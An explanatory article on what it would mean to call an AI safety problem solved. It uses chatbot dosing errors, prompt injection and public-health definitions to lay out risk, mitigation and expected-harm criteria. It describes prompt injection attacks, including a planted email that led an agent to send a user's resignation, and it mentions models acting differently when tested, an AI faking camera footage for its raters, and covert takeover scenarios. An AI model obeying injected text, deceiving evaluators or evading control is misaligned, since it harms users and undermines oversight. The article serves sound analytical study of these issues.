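# Criteria for declaring an AI safety problem solved

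## Harm, risk and the idea of a solved safety problem

AI safety is the field that studies how artificial intelligence systems cause harm and how people can prevent it. In 2026 its researchers disagreed about how much progress they had made on alignment, the work of making AI systems do what their makers intend. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* recounts that some thought much of this work was nearly done, while others thought the hardest part was still untouched. People on both sides rarely stated what "solved" would mean.

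Engineers in older industries have dealt with the question of when a safety problem is solved for much longer, and most of the useful vocabulary comes from them. Many product standards take their definitions from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide by two worldwide federations of national standards bodies. These definitions apply fairly well to AI, though they need some care.

### Hazard, harm and risk

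A chatbot that answers questions about medicines can sometimes give a wrong dose. In *Can I Take Another Dose?*, Kousar, Han and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, a question from Reddit about the painkiller paracetamol (acetaminophen in the US). The model approved taking 2,000 mg at once, twice a day. It had checked the daily total of 4,000 mg but not the 1,000 mg limit on a single dose.

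A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, in this case a chatbot that can approve an excessive dose. *Harm* is the damage itself. ISO/IEC define it as injury, damage to health, or damage to property or the environment. The *Risk Lexicon* from OPSS, Britain's product-safety regulator, also includes mental, social and economic damage. This broader definition suits AI better because a system that only produces text can still cause financial loss. Under either definition, comparing two amounts of harm requires a unit, such as deaths, dollars or days in hospital.

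A wrong answer about medication causes harm only if somebody reads it, believes it and swallows the tablets. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) call laying out such steps scenario building, and they complain that AI developers mostly skip it and measure their models' capabilities instead. Touzet and colleagues treat a capability as a source of risk, a starting input to a calculation that should produce an amount of harm and its likelihood.

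*Severity* is how much harm one occurrence of the failure does. It depends on the person affected as well as on the mistake, since the same wrong dose can pass unnoticed in one person and put another in hospital. *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function*, a study that used data from real elderly patients, found that the potential harm of chatbot advice was greater for patients with worse kidney function and for those taking more medicines.

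*Frequency* is how often the failure occurs, and it means little without a stated denominator. Kousar and colleagues built a test of 230 questions about paracetamol and ibuprofen, most of them from Reddit, and two people labelled each proposed dose as permitted, prohibited or impossible to judge from the information given. GPT-4o-mini approved 48.2% of the 114 prohibited doses. That rate is per prohibited dose in the test, and the researchers warn that their questions do not reflect how often people ask such things. If, hypothetically, one real dosing question in fifty proposed a prohibited dose, the same model would wrongly approve about one dosing question in a hundred. Both rates describe the same fault, but a careless reader could find the first alarming and the second tolerable.

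*Exposure* is the number of interactions or people that the failure could reach. For general-purpose AI, the upper bound is very large. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the users of leading systems at 700 million a week or more. Far fewer people take a painkiller, ask a chatbot about it and act on the reply, but a survey of 21,000 American adults that Kousar and colleagues cite gives some idea of the scale, with 29.4% having taken acetaminophen within the previous seven days.

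*Risk*, in the ISO/IEC definition, combines the probability that harm occurs with the severity of that harm, and the simplest way to combine them is to multiply frequency by severity. The probability depends on exposure, on how often the hazardous event happens, and on whether people can still avoid or limit the damage. A user who reads the packet before swallowing anything has avoided it. (A different ISO standard, on the management of organisations, uses "risk" for any effect of uncertainty on objectives, good effects included. Safety engineers generally keep to the narrower sense.)

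A *mitigation* lowers the frequency or severity of a failure without removing its cause. OPSS similarly defines risk mitigation as action that limits harm but does "not usually eliminate" it. Kousar and colleagues tested a simple mitigation on eight models by adding a reminder to the prompt to check the strength of the drug, the earlier doses, the time elapsed, the 24-hour total and any missing information. False approvals fell in all eight, by a median of 9.2 percentage points. In Mistral-7B, the worst of the eight, the rate fell only from 60.5% to 59.6%. In GPT-5.4-mini it fell to zero, but largely because the model now answered that most questions were impossible to judge. Its overall accuracy fell to 30.9%, slightly below the score for always answering yes.

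*Residual risk is* the risk that remains once all the safeguards are in place. ISO/IEC assume that every product has some, and define safety as freedom from risk that is "not tolerable", where the tolerable level depends on the current values of society. They consider the popular idea that "safe" means protected from all hazards a misunderstanding, and advise writers of standards to say "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet". By this definition, a chatbot that still occasionally gives a wrong dose might count as safe. Whether it does depends on the limit someone chooses for tolerable risk, which can't be determined by measuring the chatbot.

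### One answer, one model, a whole class

When somebody says that "the wrong-dose problem" is solved, the phrase can refer to at least three different things.

A safety problem can mean a single bad answer. A developer could make sure that GPT-4o-mini never again approves 2,000 mg of paracetamol in reply to that Reddit question. This would be worth doing, but it would reveal almost nothing about how the model would answer the next question, and it might not even settle how it answers the same question again. In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026) asked six free chatbots, in the versions available in mid-2025, for antibiotic doses in three invented cases of severe kidney injury. Each investigator also gave one of the chatbots the same prompts three times, in a fresh browser session each time. The average gap between the lowest and highest daily dose was 50% for OpenEvidence,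 a chatbot made for clinicians, and 469% for ChatGPT, so ChatGPT's highest dose was on average well over five times its lowest. The sample is tiny and the cases were hard, but the results are enough to show that one good reply from such a system is weak evidence about the replies that follow.

The phrase can also refer to a single model, in which case the relevant fact is a rate over many questions. Kousar and colleagues collected five replies to each question and scored the most common one. Consistency was a poor guide to correctness. On average, 92.6% of GPT-4o-mini's replies to a question agreed with its most common answer, but it still approved nearly half the prohibited doses.

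The widest reading covers a whole class of systems, such as every chatbot that works by predicting text. With no checklist in the prompt, all eight models wrongly approved some prohibited doses, at rates from 14.0% to 60.5%. Larger models were not reliably better. In three models of the Qwen2.5 family, the rate was 28.9% for the smallest, 14.0% for the middle one and 24.6% for the largest. A failure found across different makers and sizes probably has a shared cause, which replacing one model with another will not remove. But five of the eight were fairly small models that anyone can download, and a claim that all chatbots have or lack this failure would have to cover the strongest systems too.

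The difference in scope explains some of the disagreement over alignment. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment methods, describes most current language models as "pretty well aligned" in an essay titled *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. The two claims are consistent because the first is about existing models, while the second also covers systems nobody has built yet.

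### Accidents, misuse and loss of control

The meaning of a failure rate also depends on how harm comes about. Bengio and Clare's international report sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Systemic risks, such as effects on the labour market, come from wide deployment itself, and often there is no single failure to count. Malfunctions include both ordinary unreliability and loss of control, which are better treated separately here.

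The wrong dose is an accident because the user wants a correct answer, the developer wants to give one, and nobody steers the conversation towards the error. If the system fails on a fixed share of dosing questions, such as one in a hundred, the number of wrong replies rises in proportion to the number of users. Accidents also include much careless use, which ISO/IEC cover under "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning readily predictable human behaviour that the supplier did not intend. An example is a person in pain who doubles the dose. Designers have to allow for such people, explicitly including children and the elderly.

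In deliberate misuse, somebody intends the harm. If a user who wants to poison a relative asks how much of a medicine would do it, the failure is a *correct* answer, so improving accuracy could make things worse. Suppose the chatbot refuses such requests 99 times out of 100. If attempts are independent, a person who tries a hundred times has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of getting through at least once. Real attackers can do better than repeating the same request. Bengio and Clare report that users can still sometimes obtain harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. An average over ordinary traffic therefore understates what a determined person can extract, and the effort needed for a successful attack is a more informative measure.

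Loss of control refers to AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way for people to regain it. A stretched version of the medicine example would be a very capable system that runs a hospital's drug orders, changes them for its own ends and hides the changes from the staff. The hazard here is a wrong goal more than a wrong fact. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety engineering for advanced AI, treats goal misspecification as a well-established hazard. Counting past cases is of limited use for assessing this risk, because the first occurrence might be irreversible and there may never be enough cases to estimate a frequency.

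Test results are only as reliable as the assumption that the system behaves the same way outside tests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) reports that some leading systems recognise evaluations and behave differently in them. It cites the outside evaluator Apollo Research, which concluded that its own tests of Anthropic's Claude 4.6 could not provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment. Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, thinks the effect is real but fairly small. In *Alignment is not solved*, he describes how his colleagues removed a set of training data that had made an earlier model, Opus 4.5, suspicious of tests. The resulting model was both less suspicious and less misaligned. He adds that he cannot speak for other companies' models. The two reports suggest that a low rate of bad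 behaviour in tests is some evidence of alignment, though the strength of that evidence may vary between models.

### What the label decides

People act on the belief that a problem is solved. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher quoted by Transformer, says he left his job in AI safety because he saw "no point" in more speculative work on alignment, since he expected current strategies to be enough. Funders can reason the same way with much larger sums. The Singapore Consensus, which more than a hundred contributors from 13 countries helped to prepare, is meant partly to inform research funding, and it would have little reason to include a problem that experts believe is solved.

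Decisions to release systems depend on the same judgement. Bengio and Kankanhalli's group point out that regulations and company commitments now require risk assessments, which determine whether developers may deploy systems that cost billions of dollars. Developers can also face such a decision before release. In September 2026 OpenAI said it would keep looking for technical solutions to alignment and would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". How much scaling a company should withhold under such a promise depends on how much of the problem it believes is left.

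During 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons, according to Bengio and Clare's report. These safeguards cost money and sometimes block harmless requests, and a finding that the problem was solved would remove the reason for them. If that finding were mistaken, it would first expose people to the risk that the safeguards had been reducing. Treating a solved problem as unsolved would also do harm, since doubts about reliability and security already keep organisations from adopting AI agents, the systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

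### Four questions for any declaration

Anyone who declares a safety problem solved should therefore be able to say which problem, what limit, what evidence, and for how long.

A claim that a safety problem has been solved is unclear unless it specifies the problem's scope. "Chatbots no longer give wrong doses" could refer to one reply, one model or every chatbot, and to honest users alone or to poisoners as well. The test by Kousar and colleagues covers adults and two painkillers under American labelling rules, so even a perfect score would not show that chatbots give correct doses for children or prescription drugs. Some safety problems may not be solvable. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) say in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that their list includes persistent challenges that people will have to keep managing.

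A claim that a safety problem is solved must state how much residual risk counts as low enough, unless the claim is that the failure can never happen. That limit may have to tighten as systems grow more powerful. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues roughly this about alignment, saying that models have become better aligned but not by enough to match the higher stakes. Stuart Russell, a professor of AI, has taken the unusual step of proposing a standard. Transformer reports him saying that companies must make their systems "millions of times safer" to reach the level of risk that people accept from nuclear reactors.

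GPT-5.4-mini with a checklist approved none of 114 prohibited doses in a test that used one wording of the prompt. The result is not direct evidence of how the model would answer the millions of questions that real people phrase in their own way, and it is even weaker evidence of how the model would respond to someone trying to make it fail.

A safety problem declared solved may not stay solved. Developers replace their models and users find new uses for them, so a chatbot that passed its tests in spring may be a different system by autumn. The tolerable level of risk can also change. ISO/IEC call for reviewing it, in particular when advances in technology or knowledge make further improvement economically feasible, so a rate of wrong doses that was once acceptable may stop being acceptable when a lower rate becomes feasible.

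## Solving a problem compared with mitigating it

Mitigation leaves the cause of a failure in place. People who work on AI safety disagree about whether enough mitigation can amount to a solution, largely because they judge solutions by different criteria. Some want the cause removed. Others would accept a small residual risk, a long search that finds no way for the system to fail, agreement among experts, or a system that is safe and still useful. Prompt injection, an attack on AI systems that read other people's text, is convenient for comparing these criteria because it closely resembles an older problem that engineers solved.

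### Removing the cause

The older problem is SQL injection. SQL is the language in which programs send commands to databases. A carelessly written website builds its command by pasting in whatever the visitor typed, such as a name in a search box. A visitor who types SQL instead can make the database run it, and may be able to copy or change everything stored there. The solution is the parameterised query, in which the programmer writes the command beforehand with a placeholder for the visitor's text, and the program sends that text separately. The database treats the text only as a value, so no wording can turn it into a command.

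Prompt injection is an attack on large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. A recruiter's software might instruct a model to score job applications and feed it each applicant's CV. If an applicant hides an instruction in the CV to approve it for interview, the model may follow that instruction. This example comes from *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). He wrote it after noticing that many experienced security professionals assumed prompt injection was similar to SQL injection.

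An LLM has no separate channel for commands. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from a single sequence that includes both the recruiter's instruction and the applicant's hidden line. Developers can label the untrusted text, train the model to give it less weight, or scan it for signs of an attack. David C regards all of these as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't have one. He thinks there is a good chance nobody will ever fix prompt injection the way parameterised queries fixed SQL injection, and he tells the people responsible for such systems to treat it as a residual risk. Much of his practical advice is about limiting the damage, for example by ensuring that a model has no more privileges than a stranger while it reads that stranger's email.

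Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) made much the same forecast about the company's own product, a web browser with an AI agent that can click, type and send email for the user. OpenAI had trained another model to attack Atlas, rewarding the attacker for successful injections and letting it rehearse each one in a simulator. In one demonstration, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI retrained the agent against such attacks and released the new version, but it still expects that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, will never be fully "solved".

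Evidence from 2026 points the same way. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (2026) covers a June talk in which Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), called prompt injection an unsolved problem of architecture and said that some familiar defences had backfired. In some attacks, a list of pre-approved commands helped the attacker because it already included the commands the hijacked agent needed. In August the NCSC urged organisations to limit what agents can access, monitor them and keep the ability to shut them down at once, according to MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026). Companies that sell agents have also become fairly open about the limits. Constantin (2026), in *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail*, quotes the head of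 one such company in December: "No vendor can honestly promise to catch every injection."

Removing the cause is attractive as a criterion because the result doesn't depend on how clever the attacker is. Its weakness is that a failure has several causes, and somebody has to decide which one counts. SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta* describes CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind in which the model only proposes actions, and an ordinary program with fixed rules decides whether to carry them out. The model inside such a system is as easy to confuse as before, but its confusion can no longer reach the user's bank account unless the rules allow it. If the cause of prompt injection is that models mix up data and instructions, CaMeL leaves it untouched. If the cause is an unguarded path from text to action, CaMeL may remove most of it. (No mainstream agent software had adopted the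 design when SC Media's article appeared, so for the moment the question is theoretical.)

Developers also have to apply a known fix to the systems that need it. Programmers first described SQL injection in the 1990s, but according to David C, attacks peaked around 2010 because databases had spread to many websites, few of which had defences. A decade of break-ins led to better defaults, and the attack is now rare, though it still occurs where somebody pastes a visitor's text into a database command.

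### Keeping the risk below a limit

Under ISO/IEC's definition, a system is safe if its residual risk is tolerable, even if the cause of that risk remains. By this standard, a sufficiently strong mitigation is a solution, and solving a problem differs from mitigating it only in degree.

Some researchers would apply this even to AI that could cause a catastrophe. Davidad (2023), in *A list of core AI safety problems*, outlines a system in which people write a model of the world and a description of what would count as a catastrophe, both in a formal language. A powerful AI then searches for plans and must supply, with each one, a mathematical certificate that a much simpler program can check. The certificate would prove that the probability of catastrophe stays within a stated bound. Davidad does not expect it to prove that no catastrophe will follow, since nobody can know enough about the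 world to exclude an unlucky coincidence.

Davidad also has an unusual reason for not seeking certainty. An AI rewarded for making success ever more probable can nearly always raise the probability a little by acquiring more power, which creates another risk. He would therefore stop rewarding increases above some reasonable probability, such as 98%.

A guaranteed bound holds only for the world model used to calculate it. If the model leaves something out, such as how people respond to very skilful persuasion, the bound doesn't cover it. A commenter on Davidad's post doubted that anyone could check such large models. Davidad replied that sound bounds are possible in principle but might be too loose to justify acting on a plan, in which case the plan would not be used. He agreed that building the world model could be the hard part.

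With more ordinary systems, the trouble is that a developer can call almost any problem solved by setting the limit high enough. Neither David C nor OpenAI names an acceptable level of prompt injection, although David C says an LLM may be the wrong tool where an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk.

Mitigation also keeps a risk low only while someone keeps up the work. OpenAI describes a loop in which its automated attacker finds a new class of attack, engineers train the model against it, and the search restarts. If the company stopped, outside attackers would presumably catch up. Parameterised queries need no such upkeep once a programmer has written them correctly.

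### Finding no plausible story of failure

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described a stricter working criterion in 2021. He wanted a training method for which nobody could tell a plausible story of how it leads to egregious misalignment, his term for an AI that strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. He rejects a method as soon as he finds a story consistent with everything he knows about the world, even if the story is unlikely. He also rejects methods that would leave the resulting AI unable to compete with AIs built less carefully.

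In one of Christiano's examples, an AI watches the world through cameras and learns to predict what they will show. People rate the predicted footage for various plans, and the AI looks for plans that they would rate highly. If the AI understands the world better than its raters do, it could find a plan that secretly takes control of the cameras and feeds them fake footage that looks better than anything real. Christiano did not know whether or when this would happen, though he thought it fairly likely eventually. The possibility was enough for him to keep looking for another method.

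Christiano tests the stories of failure as well as the methods. In one story, an AI predicts everything by simulating the world atom by atom, in terms no human could connect with ordinary concepts. This turned out to be impossible because the computer would have to simulate itself in full detail. But the objection didn't rule out a more modest version, in which the AI reasons in unfamiliar but simpler concepts, so the method stayed rejected. He put the chance of finding a strategy that survives this process at 25% to 50%.

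Failing to find a plausible story of how a method could fail can reflect the limits of the searchers as well as the strength of the method. OpenAI's trained attacker produced some strategies against Atlas that had not appeared in the company's own human testing or in outside reports. Before the attacker ran, an honest team could have said that it knew of no such strategies, even though they existed. Readers also differ on what counts as plausible, so a strict reader can dismiss nearly every story as far-fetched while a generous one can always find another.

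Christiano expected that the criterion would lead, at best, to a set of convincing arguments and some years of searching for a plausible failure without finding one. He thought experiments could still reveal problems that the arguments had missed. The criterion is good for showing that a problem remains unsolved, because one credible story of failure is enough to show this, however much clean test data there is.

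### Convincing the experts

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI gave a new team four years to solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than humans. The team would build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, check it, and then use many copies of it to work on aligning superintelligence. According to a footnote, the goal also included providing "evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety community".

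The footnote doesn't specify what evidence would be convincing. Soon after the announcement, Daniel Filan interviewed Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*. Leike wanted much more confidence in success than a set of empirical evaluations could give him. He hoped for some formal verification, or perhaps a learning algorithm with theoretical guarantees, but said he didn't really know what sufficient confidence would look like and didn't think anyone else did.

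The project lasted less than a year. Leike and his co-leader, OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024. Quartz reported that OpenAI then confirmed it had disbanded the team and that other research groups would absorb its work. The company had promised the project 20% of the computing power it had secured by the time of the announcement, but Fortune (2024) reported that it never kept the promise. OpenAI dissolved the team before it had a solution to present, so the research community never had to decide whether a solution was convincing.

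Expert agreement has an advantage over a developer's own verdict because outsiders can look for errors that the developer missed or had reasons to overlook. But experts can all make the same mistake. David C wrote his post because people with long experience of web security were applying a solution for SQL injection to a problem it doesn't fit, a mistake that came more naturally to those who knew more about SQL injection. There is also no settled list of experts whose agreement counts. Alignment researchers were so divided in 2026 that a developer could declare the problem solved or unsolved by choosing which of them to ask.

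Conviction is perhaps better treated as a check on the other criteria. If a developer claims to have removed a cause or kept a risk below a limit, informed people should be able to examine the evidence and be convinced by it. Their belief adds very little if they hold it without such evidence.

### Safety together with the benefits

A chatbot that refuses every question will never approve an excessive dose of paracetamol, but most people would hesitate to call that a solution. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith likewise defines a solution so that safety without usefulness does not qualify. His definition concerns superintelligent agents, which are systems that pursue goals and are vastly better than any human expert at almost every mental task.

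Carlsmith starts from two goals. *Safety*, in his narrow sense, means avoiding a loss of control, in which AI systems that seek power against their makers' intentions become the dominant actors on the planet. *Benefits* means gaining access to the main good things that superintelligent AI could do, such as curing diseases. This goal is met even if people could use the AI to cure cancer but decide not to. For Carlsmith, the core of the alignment problem is that pursuing the benefits can compromise safety.

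People have *avoided* the problem if they never build superintelligent agents. They have *handled* it if they build such agents and stay safe, but can't safely use the agents' main abilities, perhaps because they dare to use them only for mathematics or in a sealed environment. To *solve* it, they have to build the agents, stay safe, have access to the main benefits, and be able to use the agents' main useful abilities safely. Avoiding and handling can also be victories in Carlsmith's terms if the benefits come from somewhere else, such as narrower AI systems. If they don't, he calls the result "costly non-failure", and he thinks people should accept it when the alternative is losing control.

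Carlsmith's definition demands a lot of usefulness but requires surprisingly little about how long safety lasts. He considers several stricter standards and declines to require them, including permanent safety, under which loss of control can never happen again, and safety at all scales, under which people could continue safely to the most powerful AI physically possible. He doesn't even require safety for the first few decades. Somebody could solve the problem in his sense and lose control the next day because a less careful competitor had already let a dangerous system loose.

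Carlsmith admits that it sounds strange to solve a problem and then fail on it. He accepts this because a safe superintelligence could help with everything that follows, including by helping to design its successors or warning that no safe successor is possible. He thinks that trying to settle the whole future in advance is an attempt to control too much. This standard is sensible as a research goal, but using it to publicly declare the problem solved would mislead, because most people who hear "solved" will assume that the danger has passed. Governments or companies might then drop precautions that Carlsmith himself would keep.

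Requiring benefits can also distort judgement, because a developer can use the requirement to argue for tolerating more risk whenever a safeguard makes a product less useful. Carlsmith limits this by counting any safety failure as an overall failure, however large the benefits. A company that adapts his idea to everyday products would need a similar rule.

### How much of the gap a mitigation closes

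The automated alignment researcher that OpenAI planned in 2023 now exists in a limited form at a rival company. In August 2026 Anthropic published *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner. Jan Hendrik Kirchner is among the safety researchers Fortune (2024) lists as having left OpenAI after Sutskever and Leike resigned. The title refers to mitigation, not solution, and the experiment is a good example of what researchers usually measure when they report mitigation.

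Researchers chose ten faults in small open models and had teams of five agents, each running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, try to correct them one at a time. An agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour and sent it to a separate program for scoring. It then tried again, for up to 48 hours.

| Failure | Behaviour that the tests penalise |
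|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Giving up a true answer because the user believes something else |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with a harmful request in a deceptive wrapping |
| Prompt injection | Following an instruction hidden in data or in a tool's output |
| Power seeking | Taking covert or harmful actions for a needless advantage |
| Deception | Stating, under pressure, something the model otherwise treats as false |
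| Hallucination | Making claims that a supplied source does not support |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape the text |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information where it should not |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without signalling what it does not know |

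For each test, Chen and colleagues computed a *closed fraction*:

closed fraction = (score after training − baseline score) / (optimum score − baseline score)

The baseline is the small model's score before training, and the optimum is a perfect score of 1. On one hallucination test, the baseline was 0.577, so training that raised the score to 0.9 would have closed 0.323 / 0.423, or about 76%, of the gap between baseline and optimum. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five tests for each fault. A geometric mean multiplies the values together before taking a root, so a method that made no progress on one test scored zero overall.

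Anthropic reports that automated researchers closed an average of 85% of the gap on deception across several runs, while methods proposed by six experienced human researchers closed an average of 20%. The humans could not revise their proposals after seeing results, and luck somewhat inflates the agents' figure because it is the best of many attempts. The fraction closed ranged from 26% to 96% across the ten faults. The improvements also carried over, at least in part, to tests the agents had never seen, which is better evidence of a real change in behaviour than the 85% figure.

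How often a model still fails after closing 85% of a gap depends on how large the gap was. Suppose the score is the share of test questions a model handles correctly. A model that starts at 20% and closes 85% of its gap ends at 88%, so it still fails on 12% of questions. A model that starts at 90% and closes 85% of its gap ends at 98.5% and fails on 1.5%. The first model fails eight times as often as the second. A developer could even increase the percentage of the gap it closes by starting from a worse model. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose models with plenty of room for improvement, which suits an experiment on training methods but makes the results a poor guide to how safe any model is.

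Even a closed fraction of 100% would also leave a good deal of room for rarer failures, because the tests averaged about 200 examples each. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some faults may have no test because they are new or too rare.

In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of that version's gap on an audit covering all ten faults. The Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released, after its full alignment training, had closed 72%, so Anthropic plainly did not treat closing the whole gap as a condition for release. The audit uses invented scenarios meant to provoke bad behaviour, and a judge scores the worst moment in each conversation, so the remaining 28% is not a failure rate in ordinary use.

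The study has a requirement similar to Carlsmith's demand for benefits. The researchers gave each trained model three capability tests: 300 general knowledge questions, 200 mathematics problems and 200 tasks that check whether it follows precise instructions. They discarded a method if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any test fell entirely below the original model's. Because the tests have so few questions, the intervals are wide, and a model's score could drop by roughly 11 to 13 percentage points before the method was discarded.

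That allowance mattered because instruction-following fell in all ten of the winning models, and for five of the faults, including deception and prompt injection, it fell by between 9.5 and 12 points. Anthropic's summary says that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities", but the study's appendix describes the check as ruling out a collapse, not certifying that abilities were unchanged. Because instruction-following fell in all ten models, the drop looks more like a real loss of capability than noise.

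### Control, elimination and eradication

Public health has separate words for degrees of success against a disease, and AI safety mostly lacks equivalents. Experts at a 1997 workshop in Dahlem, Berlin, wrote definitions that are still widely used. *Control* means that deliberate effort has reduced a disease to a locally acceptable level and must continue. *Elimination* means that a defined area, such as a country, has no new cases, but the effort must continue because travellers can bring the disease back. *Eradication* means that new infections have stopped permanently worldwide, so vaccination and other measures can end.

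Smallpox is the only human disease that has been eradicated. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977, and the World Health Organization (WHO) declared the disease eradicated in May 1980. Inspectors certified a country only after at least two years of active searching had found no cases. For polio, a region must go at least three years without the wild virus, under good surveillance, to be certified. Polio is harder to certify partly because infections are harder to notice. Smallpox gave nearly everyone it infected a conspicuous rash, but only about one polio infection in 200 causes paralysis, so the virus can circulate for a long time with no visible cases.

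Even these carefully defined terms have come to be used more loosely. In 1991 WHO set a target of fewer than one registered leprosy patient per 10,000 people and called it elimination "as a public health problem". The world as a whole reached the target in 2000, but doctors still found about 200,000 new cases in 2019. The word "elimination" suggests zero cases, although the target allowed some, and declaring an AI problem eliminated could create the same confusion.

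SQL injection is close to elimination. Websites that use parameterised queries correctly are free of it, but programmers have to keep using them. Prompt injection is at best under control, and the 85% figure for deception is progress towards control in one small model. Certification periods are harder to apply to AI safety. They work for diseases because a circulating virus will eventually make somebody ill, whether or not inspectors are looking. Human attackers, however, can wait until a defence is out of date, and an AI system that recognises tests might behave well for as long as the testing lasts. A certification period is also counted from the last known case, and for loss of control there may not be one.

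### The five criteria applied to prompt injection

Carlsmith wrote about superintelligence, so the last row of the table borrows his distinctions for a much smaller problem.

| Criterion | Prompt injection at the end of 2026 | Solved? |
|---|---|---|
| The cause is gone | Models still read instructions and data as one sequence. Designs such as CaMeL put a barrier outside the model, but SC Media found none in mainstream agent software. | No |
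| Residual risk is below a limit | David C and OpenAI expect a lasting risk and give no acceptable level. An agent with few privileges might meet a limit that an agent with access to a bank account would not. | Undecided until someone sets a limit for a particular use |
| Nobody can tell a plausible story of failure | The resignation email is such a story, and OpenAI made it happen in a demonstration. | No |
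| Experts are convinced | The specialists who have spoken publicly, such as Fogel in Infosecurity Magazine, are mostly convinced of the opposite. | No |
| Safety comes with the benefits | Users can avoid the problem by not using agents, or handle it by keeping them logged out of accounts, as OpenAI advises where possible. An agent that can freely read strangers' messages and act on private accounts is still exposed. | No, though sometimes avoided or handled |

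## Expected harm as frequency times severity

To show that a residual risk is below some limit, a developer first has to express it as an amount. The usual choice is expected harm, the average harm over many repetitions. An analyst lists the ways a system can fail, multiplies the probability of each failure by its severity, and adds up the results:

expected harm per interaction = Σ (pᵢ × sᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability that failure i happens in one interaction, and sᵢ is its severity. The EU's AI Act defines risk as a "combination" of probability and severity but doesn't specify how to combine them. In *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) call this sum the most straightforward reading but don't think it is enough by itself.

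Multiplying by the exposure, n interactions a year, gives the expected harm for a year:

expected harm per year = n × Σ (pᵢ × sᵢ)

Suppose a chatbot's answers injure somebody once in ten million interactions, and people use it a billion times a year. The probability of injury in any one interaction is 0.00001%, but the expected number of injuries is 100 a year, and a year without any is practically impossible. Gasiola and colleagues point out that the Act leaves open whether the probability refers to one interaction or to a whole year. They worry about "risk hacking", in which companies pick whichever reading puts their system in a lower risk class.

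The sum also includes only the failures that someone thought to list. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) suspect that many risks from advanced AI involve "unknown unknowns", which the sum omits until someone discovers them.

### Subtracting what would have happened anyway

Some of the harm that people suffer while using an AI system would have happened without it. Marginal risk leaves that part out:

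marginal risk = expected harm with the system − expected harm without it

Suppose a chatbot's dosing advice injures 100 people a year, but without it 150 of its users would have injured themselves by guessing the dose. The marginal risk is then −50 injuries a year, so the chatbot makes its users safer on average.

Koessler and colleagues recommend using marginal risk where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, and stating the increase as an absolute amount, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Where AI creates a new danger, such as a system escaping human control, there is no existing risk to subtract.

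It is often unclear what "without the system" should mean. It could mean a world that has no AI, or one in which competitors' systems are already on sale. Suppose five companies each release a model that makes the same attack possible. Each model adds almost no harm compared with a world that already has the other four, yet together the five are responsible for all of the added harm. Koessler and colleagues fear a similar result if companies also count the systems they expect competitors to release, since each could then behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

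### Two failures with the same expected harm

Failure A costs $1 and happens once in 1,000 interactions. Failure B costs $1 million and happens once in a billion.

| | Failure A | Failure B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm per interaction | $1 × 1/1,000 = $0.001 | $1,000,000 × 1/1,000,000,000 = $0.001 |
| Expected harm over a billion interactions | $1 million | $1 million |
| What is likely to happen over a billion interactions | Between about 998,000 and 1,002,000 losses of $1 | No loss (37%), one loss (37%), or two or more losses (26%) |

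The 37% chance that B never happens is the chance of avoiding it once, multiplied by itself a billion times, or (1 − 10⁻⁹)^(10⁹) ≈ 1/e ≈ 0.37. The likely outcomes for both A and B depend on failures being independent. If a faulty update made thousands of conversations go wrong together, the expected harm of A could stay the same, but the actual harm would vary much more from year to year.

For a company that handles a billion interactions a year, the annual cost of A is predictable. The company could set aside $1 million for refunds and be right to within a fraction of a percent. B would cause no loss in more than a third of years, and a developer could easily mistake such a year for evidence that the problem was gone. In about one year in four, B would cost $2 million or more. This difference in predictability shrinks as the number of interactions grows. Over a trillion interactions, B happens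 about 1,000 times, give or take 32, so its total cost is also fairly predictable.

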